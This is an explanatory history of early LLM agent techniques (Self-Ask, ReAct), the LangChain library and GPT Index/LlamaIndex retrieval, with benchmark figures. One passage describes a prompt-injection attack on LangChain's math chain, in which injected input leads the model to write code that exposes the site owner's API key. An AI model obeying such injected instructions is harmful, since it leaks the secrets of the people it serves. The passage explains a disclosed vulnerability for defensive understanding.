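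Self-Ask makes the model write down these intermediate facts. The examples in the prompt show a model writing "Follow-up question:", answering that question, and repeating this until it writes "So the final answer is:". Without a search engine, the whole process happens in one call, so it is a form of chain-of-thought prompting with labels. Mialon and colleagues note that the labels make the output easier to parse. The labels also make it easy to add a search engine. Code can stop the model after each follow-up question, send the question to Google and insert the result as the answer. Self-Ask with search is an agent loop with a single tool, in which the model chooses what to look up and when to give the final answer.

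According to The Decoder, Self-Ask outperformed direct prompting, chain-of-thought prompting and plain Google searches on several sets of multi-step questions, and adding search made it even more reliable. One reason is that Self-Ask breaks a question that no single web page answers into questions that a search engine can answer.

A search loop can do considerably worse than asking the model directly. Khattab and colleagues compared their own search programs with a self-ask pipeline and with GPT-3.5 without search. Their programs scored up to 120 percent higher than GPT-3.5 alone and up to 290 percent higher than the self-ask pipeline. On the task with the 290 percent difference, the self-ask pipeline therefore scored at most 56 percent (2.2 ÷ 3.9) of what GPT-3.5 scored alone. However, Khattab and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they had little incentive to tune the self-ask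 pipeline.

### ReAct

*ReAct*, also from October 2022, gave the model several tools and had it write a thought before each action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google (2022) tested the method mainly with PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model from the chain-of-thought experiments.

For factual questions, the model had three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if no page had that exact name. "Lookup" found the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and "Finish" gave the answer. The prompt contained three to six examples the researchers had solved by hand.

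HotpotQA questions require information from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote among 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
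| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone scored slightly below both chain-of-thought prompting and a plain prompt, even though it could consult Wikipedia and they could not. On FEVER, it beat chain-of-thought prompting by 4.6 points but beat a majority vote over several chain-of-thought answers by only half a point. The best results came from combining ReAct with the vote, either by switching to the vote when ReAct ran out of steps or by switching to ReAct when no answer won at least half of the votes.

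Yao and colleagues then read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of chain-of-thought prompting's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47 percent of ReAct's failures, compared with 16 percent for chain-of-thought prompting. Of the correct answers, 94 percent of ReAct's rested on sound reasoning and true facts, compared with 86 percent of chain-of-thought prompting's. Counting only those answers, ReAct scored about 25.8 percent and chain-of-thought prompting about 25.3 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few samples.

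#### Household tasks and shopping

ReAct did better on tasks that required many actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player carries out household tasks, such as finding a knife, washing it and putting it on a countertop. With its best prompt, ReAct completed 71 percent of 134 games, compared with 45 percent for the same method without thoughts. BUTLER, an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, completed 37 percent.

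The 34-point lead over BUTLER is the gap between the best of six ReAct prompts and the best of eight BUTLER runs. ReAct averaged 57 percent across its prompts, and even the worst prompt scored 48 percent. Other researchers had already done much better than BUTLER by fine-tuning the small model GPT-2 on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues mention this result in a footnote but left it out of the comparison because the model was trained on all the task types together.

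On WebShop, a simulated online store with more than a million real products, the model had to buy an item that matched a description. ReAct succeeded 40.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent without thoughts and 29.1 percent for the better of two trained systems. Human experts succeeded 59.6 percent of the time.

These results suggest that thoughts help a model keep track of a long task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. It attributes ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could affect performance. The original experiment is open to this criticism, because each prompt contained two solved games of the same type as the one the model was about to play. Resemblance alone can't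 explain the gap between 71 and 45 percent, since both versions used the same solved games. But the thoughts in the examples also included a plan for that type of game, and the model may have copied it instead of working one out.

LangChain (2022) soon offered versions of both Self-Ask and ReAct. ReAct became the better-known method, but it was not clearly better than Self-Ask at answering questions. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) lists results for the two methods with text-davinci-003 on two sets of multi-step questions. Self-Ask scored 5 to 10 points higher on all four measures.

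### How the loop fails

The simplest failure is an action that the program can't parse. The model might leave out a bracket, name a tool that doesn't exist or write a paragraph with no action in it. The program can return an error message as the next observation and let the model try again, or it can end the run. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a ReAct system that ends the run as soon as the model departs from the format. If 2 percent of actions are malformed, such a system will lose 13 percent of seven-step runs.

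Another common failure is repetition. In one ALFWorld game that Yao and colleagues reproduce, the version without thoughts found a knife and tried to wash it before walking to the sink, and the game replied that nothing happened. The model then kept revisiting the same three countertops and trying the same commands. ReAct completed this game, but in the HotpotQA tests it too sometimes got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected the cause was that the software always picked the most likely token. The record of earlier steps probably makes the problem worse, because a prompt that already contains the same action three times makes a fourth more likely.

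A limit on the number of steps at least ends such a run. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA and found that longer runs did not help. Fewer than 1 percent of the runs that reached a correct answer took all seven. A person can also intervene by editing the model's thoughts. In one failed ALFWorld game, the researchers deleted a false sentence from one thought and added a hint to a later one, and the model then completed the task.

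Poor search results caused 23 percent of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, partly because Yao and colleagues deliberately used a weak search tool that needed the exact title of a page. A bad result also stays in the prompt, and the model reasons from it in later steps. In one example, the model had to say which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. The first search returned a district of Venice, and the second found nothing. The model then wrote that About Time was a film from 2013 and concluded that San Marco came first. This happened to be correct, so it counted as a success on the benchmark.

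### From prompts to training

Some laboratories had trained models to use tools before ReAct appeared. OpenAI used human demonstrations and ratings to train WebGPT to browse the web, and Google fine-tuned LaMDA to use a search system, a calculator and a translator. Prompting, by contrast, needed only a handful of examples, and anyone with access to a model could try it.

Yao and colleagues had already found that ReAct prompting worked poorly with smaller models. On HotpotQA, it was the worst of the four prompting methods they tested with the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. They then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 runs in which the largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had reached the right answer, and ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the largest model. The smaller models could evidently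 learn to use the tools, but not from a few examples in a prompt.

In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, in which the developer lists the available tools and the model returns its choice in a structured format. According to Latent Space, this reduced but did not eliminate the need for code that parses the model's text.

More recent work uses reinforcement learning to train models to search. *ReSearch* (2025) trained models on 19,938 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that joins simple questions into longer ones. It tested them partly on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions that Press and colleagues had written for the Self-Ask paper. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning towards Multi-Step Multi-Source Search in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 39.2 percent on Bamboogle, compared with 33.3 percent for ZeroSearch, another system trained to search. *ARBOR* (2026) also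 rewards search agents for the quality of their process, which recalls Ought's case for supervising steps. It too uses Bamboogle as a test.

Models now learn when to search and how to write a query through training instead of from examples, but the code around the model still does much the same job. In *ReSearch*, a program takes each query the model writes, retrieves the five best results and returns them to the model.

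## LangChain and the packaging of chains

In early autumn 2022, anyone who wanted to try one of these methods had to copy a prompt from a paper or a tweet and write the surrounding code. That October, Harrison Chase released LangChain, a free Python library that packaged several of the methods so that a programmer could run each in four or five lines of code.

### A side project

Chase was a machine-learning engineer at Robust Intelligence, a start-up. In his interview with Latent Space, he recalled a company hackathon where he and three colleagues built a bot that answered questions using the firm's Notion pages and Slack messages. It was one of the first things he made with GPT-3. He had found an earlier version of the model interesting but too much work to use, and had missed the improved one because OpenAI barely publicised it.

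Chase was planning to leave his job, and around August and September 2022 he went to a series of meetups. The image generator Stable Diffusion had just made generative AI fashionable, but few people were building anything with language models. Those few kept writing the same pieces of code, and Chase decided to collect the common parts as a side project. Because most of them were founding start-ups, he could not use their code and took his examples from academic papers and open-source projects instead. The first release therefore contained well-known public demonstrations rather than the database tools he had seen at the meetups.

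Records from the time indicate that Chase released LangChain on 24 October 2022. The first commit in a copy of the repository has that date, and Chase gave the same date for his first tweet about the project. Chase (2024), in *LangChain's Second Birthday*, also counted the package's age from that day. Latent Space says he built and launched it between 16 and 25 October, which fits if he worked on it privately for a week first. Fortune's *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (2025) wrongly puts the start a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November. Latent Space dates the company's incorporation to January 2023, while Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, says he and Ankush Gola started the company in February.

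### Inside version 0.0.1

Chase remembers the first version of LangChain as roughly 800 lines long. In its README, the package's introductory page, he listed three aims: a full collection of the parts people might want to combine, a flexible way to combine them into a chain, and a standard format for saving and sharing the chain.

The basic parts were a prompt template, a wrapper around a model, and a class called LLMChain that joined the two. One of the README's examples, in simplified form, is:

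```
template = "Question: {question} Answer: Let's think step by step."
prompt = Prompt(template, ["question"])
chain = LLMChain(prompt, OpenAI(temperature=0))
chain.predict(question=question)
```

The question in the example is which NFL team won the Super Bowl in the year Justin Bieber was born. When the last line runs, the following happens:

1. The code puts the question into the blank in the template. The text that reaches the model is the word "Question:", the question itself, and then "Answer: Let's think step by step."
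2. The wrapper sends this text to OpenAI, with a temperature of 0 and the password-like key that identifies the user's account.
3. The model continues the text. If all goes well, it writes that Bieber was born in 1994 and then names the winner.
4. The wrapper takes the generated text out of OpenAI's response, and LLMChain returns it as a string.

No code separates the answer from the reasoning or checks either of them. The question is ambiguous, because the Dallas Cowboys won the Super Bowl played in January 1994, but the San Francisco 49ers won the one that decided the 1994 season. Without such code, a programmer would have to read the reply to find out which game it refers to.

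Programmers could do all of this without LangChain. Python can already fill in blanks in a string, and Latent Space describes the library's first commit as a light wrapper around that feature. Chase used "chain" for almost anything that took an input and returned an output. LLMChain, for example, makes only one call, so it is not a chain in Wu and colleagues' sense.

| Name in the first release | What it ran | Calls to the model |
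|---|---|---|
| LLMChain | A prompt with its blanks filled in | One |
| LLMMathChain | A prompt, then the Python code that the model wrote | One |
| SelfAskWithSearchChain | Self-Ask with a search engine | Depends on the question |
| SerpAPIChain | A Google search | None |

The loose naming had a purpose, since components with the same interface are easier to combine. For example, the Self-Ask program received the search "chain" as one of its settings. But the naming was also confusing, and by the end of November Chase had stopped treating search as a chain, according to LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2022).

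LLMMathChain automated what Riley Goodside had done by hand a few weeks earlier. Its prompt began with his warning to GPT-3 that it could not do math, and LangChain's *llm_math* describes the code as heavily borrowed from a script on the coding site Replit. In an example in LangChain's *LLM Math*, a user asks for 13 raised to the power 0.3432. The model writes two lines of Python, and LangChain runs them and returns 2.4116 to the user. LangChain does not pass the result back to the model, so this is not an agent loop.

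Chase told Latent Space that the initial release had a third ready-made program, NatBot, in which GPT-3 operated a web browser. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, had written the original script. The README for version 0.0.1 does not mention NatBot, but the next version's README lists the browser-control software that NatBot needed. Chase may have been thinking of LangChain's first few days rather than the first upload.

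### Agents, and chains that could be chained

The library's slogan was about building applications "through composability", but the first release had no general way to feed one chain into another. Chase added basic support for sequences on 21 November, four weeks after the launch. Until then, programmers had to write a simple line of Python themselves to pass the output of one LLMChain to the next.

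A day later he added agents. He had already packaged ReAct in October, but these agents were more general because the programmer could give them any list of tools. By 2023 a tool consisted of a Python function, a name and a sentence describing when to use it. The library put the names and descriptions into the prompt, so a badly worded description could lead the model to ignore the tool.

These additions were released quickly and were still rough. Chase labelled the agents commit as work in progress. Two weeks later a contributor, John McDonnell, changed the code to return a generic message when the model asked for a tool that did not exist, and noted that he had not tested the change.

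### What a common interface saves

Few of LangChain's methods were new. Chase wrote in the README that projects he had seen on Twitter inspired much of the library, and that he had built most of the early functions to recreate those projects. LangChain's own contribution was to give every model, and later every tool, the same interface.

Without a common interface, running five chains with models from four companies takes separate code for each of the twenty combinations. With one, a programmer writes each chain once and one wrapper for each company, and a sixth chain works with all four companies' models. Programmers call such an interface an abstraction because it leaves out the differences between the models. LangChain began with wrappers for OpenAI and Cohere, added the Hugging Face model library within days, and had two more providers by 10 November. Chase reports that it had more than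 70 by October 2024.

Samantha Whitmore, who added models from the company NLP Cloud on 8 November, pointed out that they did not quite fit LangChain's interface. The interface took a list of stop words with each call, but NLP Cloud accepted only one, and Whitmore thought the stop word belonged with the settings a programmer chooses once, at the start. An interface has to either ignore such details or add options for them, which make it more complicated.

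A larger difference was in the prompts. Chase conceded to Latent Space that a prompt written for one model often does not work well with another. The interface let a programmer switch models by changing one line, but the programmer might then have to rewrite the prompts and test every step again.

Some of the work LangChain saved developers was also necessary only for a time. In 2022 OpenAI had no interface for chat, so anyone building a chatbot had to store the conversation and paste it into each new prompt. Whitmore added code for this to LangChain on 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's release increased demand for chatbots. Latent Space considers this addition a major reason for the library's growth. The code became less useful in March 2023, when OpenAI released an interface that accepted a list of messages. That June, function calling made LangChain's output parsers less useful too.

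### What the interface hides

In 2023, LangChain's documentation introduced agents with a question about who an actress was dating and what his age was when raised to the power 0.23. The line of code that started the agent contained little more than this question. The printed record shows two searches, a calculation and a final answer, each of which required a call to the model. The calculator, LLMMathChain, made a fifth call of its own. Each call took time and money, but a beginner could not have told from the code that the one line would make five of them.

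More seriously, the math chain ran whatever Python the model wrote, using Python's built-in exec command, which executes any code it receives. Goodside and Sergey Karayev had warned of this danger. In Goodside's version, a person at least saw the code before it ran, but LangChain removed that step.

A programmer who asked the chain only their own arithmetic questions ran a small risk of an accident. The risk was much greater on a public website, where a stranger could type an instruction instead of an arithmetic question, an attack called prompt injection. The stranger might tell the model to write a program that prints the site owner's OpenAI key, which users following the README stored where any Python program could read it. The chain would run the program and return the key as the answer.

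On 5 April 2023, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) added the flaw to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, listing all versions of LangChain up to 0.0.131 as affected. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The score reflects what an attacker could do to an exposed system. It does not measure how many systems used the chain or whether anyone attacked them.

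A later version of the prompt, reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *prompt.py*, asks the model for an expression that the numexpr library can evaluate. Numexpr is meant for formulas rather than whole programs, so an attacker can do much less with it, but the model has to do more of the maths itself. Another README example asks how many whole numbers from 0 to 99 are divisible by 8. The model can write a Python loop to check each number and count the multiples, but to write a formula it has to work out that the answer is 96 divided by 8, plus 1.

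Other parts of the library had the same problem. By early December 2022, LangChain also had a chain that ran model-written Python, as in *PAL*, and one that ran model-written shell commands. Running the model's output was both the purpose of these chains and the source of the risk, so better code around the model could limit the damage but not remove the risk entirely.

### The complaints of 2023

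The programmer thesephist (2023), in *Updates on 2023/2/28*, called LangChain the best-known of a growing class of tools for building with language models, but had not found any of them appealing enough to adopt. The programmer was also unsure whether the founders had worked out what problem they were solving.

The most detailed criticism came in July 2023 from Max Woolf, on his blog minimaxir (2023). Woolf was building a chatbot for BuzzFeed that had to search a collection of recipes, recommend some, remember the conversation and be entertaining. He spent a month on LangChain, gave up, and wrote a simpler version of the ReAct loop himself. He says his version was immediately more accurate and better at conversation, though he gives no measurements.

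He argued, in part, that LangChain added little. He compared its tutorial examples with the same programs written with OpenAI's library. Translating a sentence took about as much code either way. Keeping track of a conversation took less code without LangChain, and the plain version showed where the program stored each message.

His other examples are more damaging because the library made the failures hard to understand. Woolf gave a LangChain agent instructions to speak like a whimsical television chef. The agent ignored them without reporting an error and greeted him with a standard offer of help. He later found the correct setting on a month-old documentation page. With that setting, the agent greeted him in character, but the program crashed.

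LangChain's built-in prompt required every reply to be in JSON, a structured text format, so that code could find the name of the tool. The crash happened because the chef's greeting was ordinary prose, which the code could not parse. Wu and colleagues had described the same kind of fault in PromptChainer, but their users could see both prompts on the screen. Woolf had to read LangChain's source code to find the instruction that his own had displaced.

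He also published a competing library, simpleaichat, alongside the criticism, so he had some interest in the outcome. But anyone could run his examples, and Chase did not dispute them.

Chase answered the complaints on the Latent Space podcast in September. He agreed that someone who only wants to call a model should do it without LangChain, but said the library was for larger applications, which need some abstraction. He compared the dispute to the old one over object-relational mappers, which let programmers work with a database without writing in its query language. Those tools make it easier to change databases but harder to see which queries the program runs, and programmers still disagree about whether they are worth using.

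That answer addresses the translation example but not the chatbot. Woolf needed retrieval, memory and an agent in one program, the sort of application Chase said LangChain was for.

Chase accepted much of the other criticism. In a popular comment on the forum Hacker News, one user wrote that connecting the calls was 5 percent of the work and that prompts and data were the other 95 percent. Chase thought 5 percent was a little low but agreed that prompts and data were the harder part. He also said that LangChain had always been good at swapping one model for another, but that its chains had not really been composable and its tools for joining them were clunky. By then the company had rewritten the documentation and released a new notation for joining steps that lets programmers see each step.

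Other users reported a similar experience. Octomind, a software company, wrote in *Why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents* that the library helped while the company's needs were simple and matched LangChain's assumptions, but that its high-level abstractions later got in the way. Octomind sympathized with the developers, because agents were changing too fast for anyone to design lasting abstractions, and recommended packaging only the low-level parts. Engineers at Microsoft who had strongly advocated LangChain in early 2023 later withdrew their unqualified endorsement. Microsoft makes a rival framework, Semantic Kernel, but these engineers had originally preferred LangChain.

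These accounts all come from people who stopped using LangChain or became less enthusiastic about it. Satisfied users seldom write about their tools, so the accounts are better evidence of how LangChain failed than of how often it did.

### LangGraph

Chase came to agree with the central complaint. In 2024 he wrote that, by the early summer of 2023, the company kept hearing that its ready-made chains were "too rigid" for real products and its ready-made agents too unreliable. A year later he described the problem as a trade of power for ease of use. The company could fix some faults, such as hidden prompts and updates that broke existing programs, but the high-level commands that helped people start also kept them from changing the details.

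The database chain shows what this rigidity meant. As Chase explained to Latent Space, the chain takes a question, finds the relevant tables, has the model write a database query, runs the query and returns the result. If a user types "hi", the chain still tries to write a query. If it picks the wrong tables or the query contains an error, it has no step to retry. An agent with the same abilities as separate tools can handle all of these cases, but it may also run for a long time, cost more and do something unexpected. Chase advised people to start with a chain and let the model make decisions only where the chain kept failing.

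LangChain's packaged versions made that difficult because each was either a finished chain or a finished agent. The company began work on LangGraph in the summer of 2023 and released it in January 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026). With LangGraph, the programmer lays out the steps and the connections between them, including loops and branches, and can set some parts in advance while leaving others to the model. LangGraph contains no hidden prompts, and it saves the state of a run so that a program can wait for a person's approval or continue after an interruption. Chase acknowledged that it takes longer to learn than the five-line examples did.

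### What remains of the first release

In October 2025 the company released langchain 1.0, a rewrite built on LangGraph. Its core is the agent loop. Programmers can insert their own code at set points in the loop to change what the model receives, which addresses the problem Woolf had with his chef chatbot.

The older chains, including LLMChain, moved to a separate package, langchain-classic, which the company has promised to support for an extended period. LLMChain is marked as outdated, and in its reference pages LangChain recommends replacing it with a single line that joins a prompt, a model and a parser with vertical bars. This line does the same work as the README example from 2022, but each step is visible. According to LangChain's *LLMMathChain*, the company will remove the math chain in version 2.0.0 and now recommends giving an agent a calculator instead.

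The company's business depends on a different product, LangSmith, which it first offered to a limited group in July 2023. LangSmith records the input and output of every call so that developers can find the one that went wrong, and lets them test changes on saved examples. Ought's ICE had recorded calls for similar reasons a year earlier. Chase says calls kept failing mainly because the model had received the wrong context, and a developer can't correct that without seeing what was in the prompt. The company kept LangSmith independent of the LangChain library, so customers who share Woolf's objections to the library can still use LangSmith.

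On 13 November 2026 LangChain announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion. Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, reports that the money will go into LangSmith. The company says that one customer, Workday, now deploys a new agent in under a day, down from five months. Chase still describes an agent's behaviour as the hard part to control.

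LangChain's website menu, as it appears above *How to build evidence-grounded agent memory with OpenWiki and Graphs*, lists three free frameworks: langchain for a quick start, LangGraph for detailed control, and deepagents for long tasks. The LangSmith products include monitoring, testing, deployment and a service for building agents without code. They also include sandboxes, which run agent-written code in isolation and would have contained the damage from the math chain's flaw.

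## GPT Index and the limit on context

Jerry Liu worked with Harrison Chase at Robust Intelligence and started his own project two weeks after LangChain came out. He said in Latent Space's *RAG Is A Hack* in September 2023 that he went on holiday the day after the company's hackathon and returned to find that Chase had started LangChain. Liu began to experiment too, but the text he tried to give GPT-3 exceeded its context window of about 4,096 tokens.

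On 5 November 2022 Liu published GPT Tree Index, a small program that used LangChain to call GPT-3. In its README, he noted that GPT-3 could use only the information in its weights and its prompt, and asked whether the model could draw on a much larger body of text without retraining. He proposed having GPT-3 build an index of the text and then use it to find the passage that answered a question.

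### Up the tree and down again

To build the index, the program does the following:

1. It cuts the text into chunks, short enough for several to fit into one prompt.
2. It puts a group of chunks into a prompt and asks GPT-3 for a summary, which becomes the parent of those chunks.
3. It groups the summaries in the same way and has GPT-3 summarise each group, and repeats this until only a few summaries remain at the top.

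To answer a question, the program works down from the top. In simplified form, the code is:

```
def query(question, nodes):
    number = choose(question, nodes)
    node = nodes[number]
    if node.is_chunk:
        return answer(question, node.text)
    return query(question, node.children)
```

The second line gives GPT-3 a numbered list of summaries and prompts it to pick the one that best answers the question. The program takes the number from the reply and goes to that summary's children. When it reaches a chunk of the original text, GPT-3 answers from that chunk. GPT-3's replies determine the path, but the depth of the tree fixes the number of steps, so the process is a branching chain rather than an agent loop.

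Suppose a text is split into 1,000 chunks and each parent node has ten children, the default given in *Tree Index*, a page of the later LlamaIndex documentation. GPT-3 writes 100 summaries of chunks and then 10 summaries of those summaries, which takes 110 calls. To answer a question, it chooses among ten options three times, then writes the answer in a fourth call. Ten chunks and their summary must fit together in GPT-3's context window, so each can have about 370 tokens. The whole text can therefore have about 370,000 tokens, about ninety times as many as the window holds.

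OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the GPT-3 model that Liu used, so a full prompt cost about 8 cents. Liu put the cost of a question about a Wikipedia article on New York City at roughly $0.40, or about five full prompts. In the example, answering a question would cost at most $0.33 and building the tree at most $9. Having GPT-3 read every chunk would cost more than $7 per question, so the tree would be cheaper in total from the second question onward. A collection ten times larger would need only one more choice per question.

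### Wrong turns

If GPT-3 makes each of the three choices correctly 90 percent of the time, it reaches the right chunk in 73 percent of cases (0.9³), because errors compound as they do in any chain. The program cannot go back up the tree, so a mistake at the top permanently rules out 900 of the 1,000 chunks. Liu later said in Exploding Gradients' *The Past, Present and Future of LlamaIndex* that errors increased with the depth and size of the tree.

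In his README, Liu answered "Kind of" to the question of whether the program worked, and he described two failures. One involved an essay by the investor Paul Graham. When asked what the author did after his time at Y Combinator, GPT-3 often reasoned correctly that he had decided to try painting, but then gave the number of a different summary. The program used only the number, so it went down the wrong branch.

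The other failure was less obvious. GPT-3 was asked to name the airports in New York City and took a wrong path through the tree, but it still answered correctly because it had learned them in training. A correct answer about a famous city is therefore poor evidence that the index works. The model would not have had this prior knowledge of a private document.

Summaries also lose detail. In the example, each summary at the top condenses 37,000 tokens of text into about 370. It will probably leave out a date that appears in only one chunk, and the summaries then won't show which branch to search for it.

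Liu published no accuracy figures, but Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Walking Down the Memory Maze*, tested a very similar design called MemWalker. They used Stable Beluga 2, a 70-billion-parameter model also with a window of 4,096 tokens. Their version could return to the parent node when a branch looked wrong, and it carried forward text from earlier nodes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the longer documents in each set.

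| Method | Stories | TV and film scripts | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 64.8 | 62.2 | 52.1 |
| Only the start of the document | 64.8 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Only the end of the document | 72.5 | 63.1 | 50.0 |
| MemWalker | 73.6 | 64.5 | 60.4 |

MemWalker scored highest on all three, but it beat cutting the document to fit by just 1 to 4 points, and the full sets had only 101 to 306 questions. Its ability to turn back mattered more. The model turned back on 15 to 19 percent of questions and still answered 60 to 79 percent of those correctly, whereas Liu's program would have had to answer from the wrong chunk.

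The method also needed a capable model. When Chen and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to give a reason before each choice, its accuracy on the stories fell from 48.1 to 39.6 percent, and the share of its replies that were valid choices fell from 97 to 73 percent. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports 66.7 percent accuracy on the stories for its own version of MemWalker. It also expresses doubt that models can navigate such a tree reliably.

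### Embedding search

In his README, Liu mentioned a simpler way to find the right chunk. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of often hundreds of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program computes a vector for every chunk once and stores it. When a question arrives, the program computes the question's vector *q* and compares it with each chunk's vector *c*:

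similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The program puts the chunks most similar to the question into the prompt, and the language model answers from them.

The 1,000-chunk example would then need one call to the language model per question instead of four, and none to build the index. This method also tolerates some error in the ranking, because eight or nine chunks fit into the prompt and the right one only has to be among them. A search through the tree has to end at exactly the right chunk.

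Liu set this method aside at first because he wanted to know whether GPT-3 could organise information and look it up using only text. He told Latent Space that embeddings had felt external to what the model could do. An early package page for GPT Index, as he soon renamed the project, lists two more experiments of this kind. One had GPT-3 extract keywords from each chunk and match them with keywords from the question. The other had it read every chunk in turn, refining its answer with each one.

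Other people mostly wanted to ask questions about their own documents. A writer at Every, for example, used the library to feed GPT-3 his journal, as he describes in *Can GPT-3 Explain My Past and Tell Me My Future?* Liu decided to make the project a practical tool, and in December 2022 he added embeddings and support for vector stores, the databases that hold them. By the spring of 2023, he said, most people started with embeddings.

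Embedding search works best when the answer is in one passage that resembles the question. It does badly on questions like "What is this book's main argument?" because no single chunk is likely to contain the answer. The summary tree is better suited to such questions, and LlamaIndex's documentation describes an option to answer directly from the summaries at the top of the tree.

Researchers were already combining search with language models. Patrick Lewis and colleagues described the approach in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, now refers to almost any system that finds relevant text and puts it into a prompt. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues explain in *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) that the earlier research made it possible to train the search model and the language model together. Developers using GPT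 Index normally left both models unchanged and chose the chunk size and the number of chunks by hand.

For this reason, Liu called RAG "just a hack", though a very good one. Nothing in such a system adjusts the search to suit the language model. But a developer needs no training data, can see which passages the model received, and can block particular users from seeing confidential documents. All of this is hard once the information is in the model's weights.

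### From GPT Index to LlamaIndex

The project became LlamaIndex in early 2023. A copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms announces a package under the new name on 16 February. That month Liu also launched LlamaHub, a collection of loaders that import text from services such as Slack and Google Drive. According to LlamaIndex (2023), the company incorporated in April and announced $8.5 million in funding in June, and its software had nearly 900,000 downloads a month by November.

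Before he committed to a company, Liu worried about how much larger context windows would affect it. He concluded that businesses had gigabytes or even petabytes of data, and sending all of it with every question would be slow and expensive. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens by November 2023, but Liu's company argued that this was still too small for even a modest dataset.

### Long windows against retrieval

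*RAGSmith* (2025) puts the largest context windows at around a million tokens. The whole 1,000-chunk collection would fit in one, so Liu's original problem no longer exists for a single long book. It remains for a company's files, since fifty gigabytes of text, a figure Liu used in the interview, is about 12 billion tokens.

A model may also use some parts of its context window less well than others. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025), Laitenberger, Manning and Nelson Liu gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about texts of different lengths. On stories of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, it scored highest, at 91.2 percent, with the whole text in the prompt. On books that averaged 184,000 tokens, too long for its window, it scored 93.1 percent with 30,000 tokens of passages found by embedding search, and adding more did not help.

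That result depended on the program putting the passages back into the order in which they appear in the book. When the most similar passages came first instead, accuracy was 87.8 percent.

GPT-4o is an old model now, and some newer results favour long windows. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason over long inputs beat both ordinary retrieval and an agent that searched repeatedly on LongBench v2, a test of long-document reasoning. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) suggests that long windows are better for questions whose evidence is spread across many documents, while retrieval is better when a few relevant passages are surrounded by irrelevant text. Retrieval also takes far less compute, and *RAGSmith* describes systems that try it first and read the full text only if needed.

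### What became of the summary tree

Later researchers kept Liu's tree but changed how a program searches it. *RAPTOR* (2024) compares the question's embedding with every chunk and every summary at once. This consistently worked better than starting at the top and working down, perhaps partly because it avoids early choices that could be wrong.

The summaries may not be worth the model calls needed to write them. Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal (2026), in *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*, built a tree without any model calls, used it only to steer the search, and gave the model only original chunks. They compared it with their own version of RAPTOR, which used summaries written by GPT-4o. The summaries scored 7.5 points higher when retrieved text was limited to 256 tokens, but the original chunks scored higher at 512 tokens and above. Even GPT-3's window was much larger than 512 tokens, though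 GPT-3 was a weaker reader than GPT-4o mini, which answered the questions in this test. On their main test, the new tree did no better than the best search without a tree.

Gupta, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval*, went back to having a language model walk down a tree of summaries. They found that a model scores the same summary differently depending on what else is in the list, so following the highest score at each level often abandons the right branch. Their system, LATTICE, deals with this in two ways:

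- It keeps a list of every branch it has not yet opened and explores the two most promising in each of 20 rounds, wherever they are in the tree. A wrong turn then wastes some computation but need not ruin the result.
- It adds a few items from other parts of the tree to each list, so that the model always has something familiar to compare with. On biology questions, leaving these out lowered the score from 69.5 to 46.9. (The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.)

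With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, LATTICE scored 46.7 on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning. The best specially trained system scored 46.8. LATTICE cost $0.38 per question, almost exactly what Liu paid in 2022, but that amount covered about forty calls. Gupta and colleagues concede that on ordinary search tasks the improvement does not justify the price.

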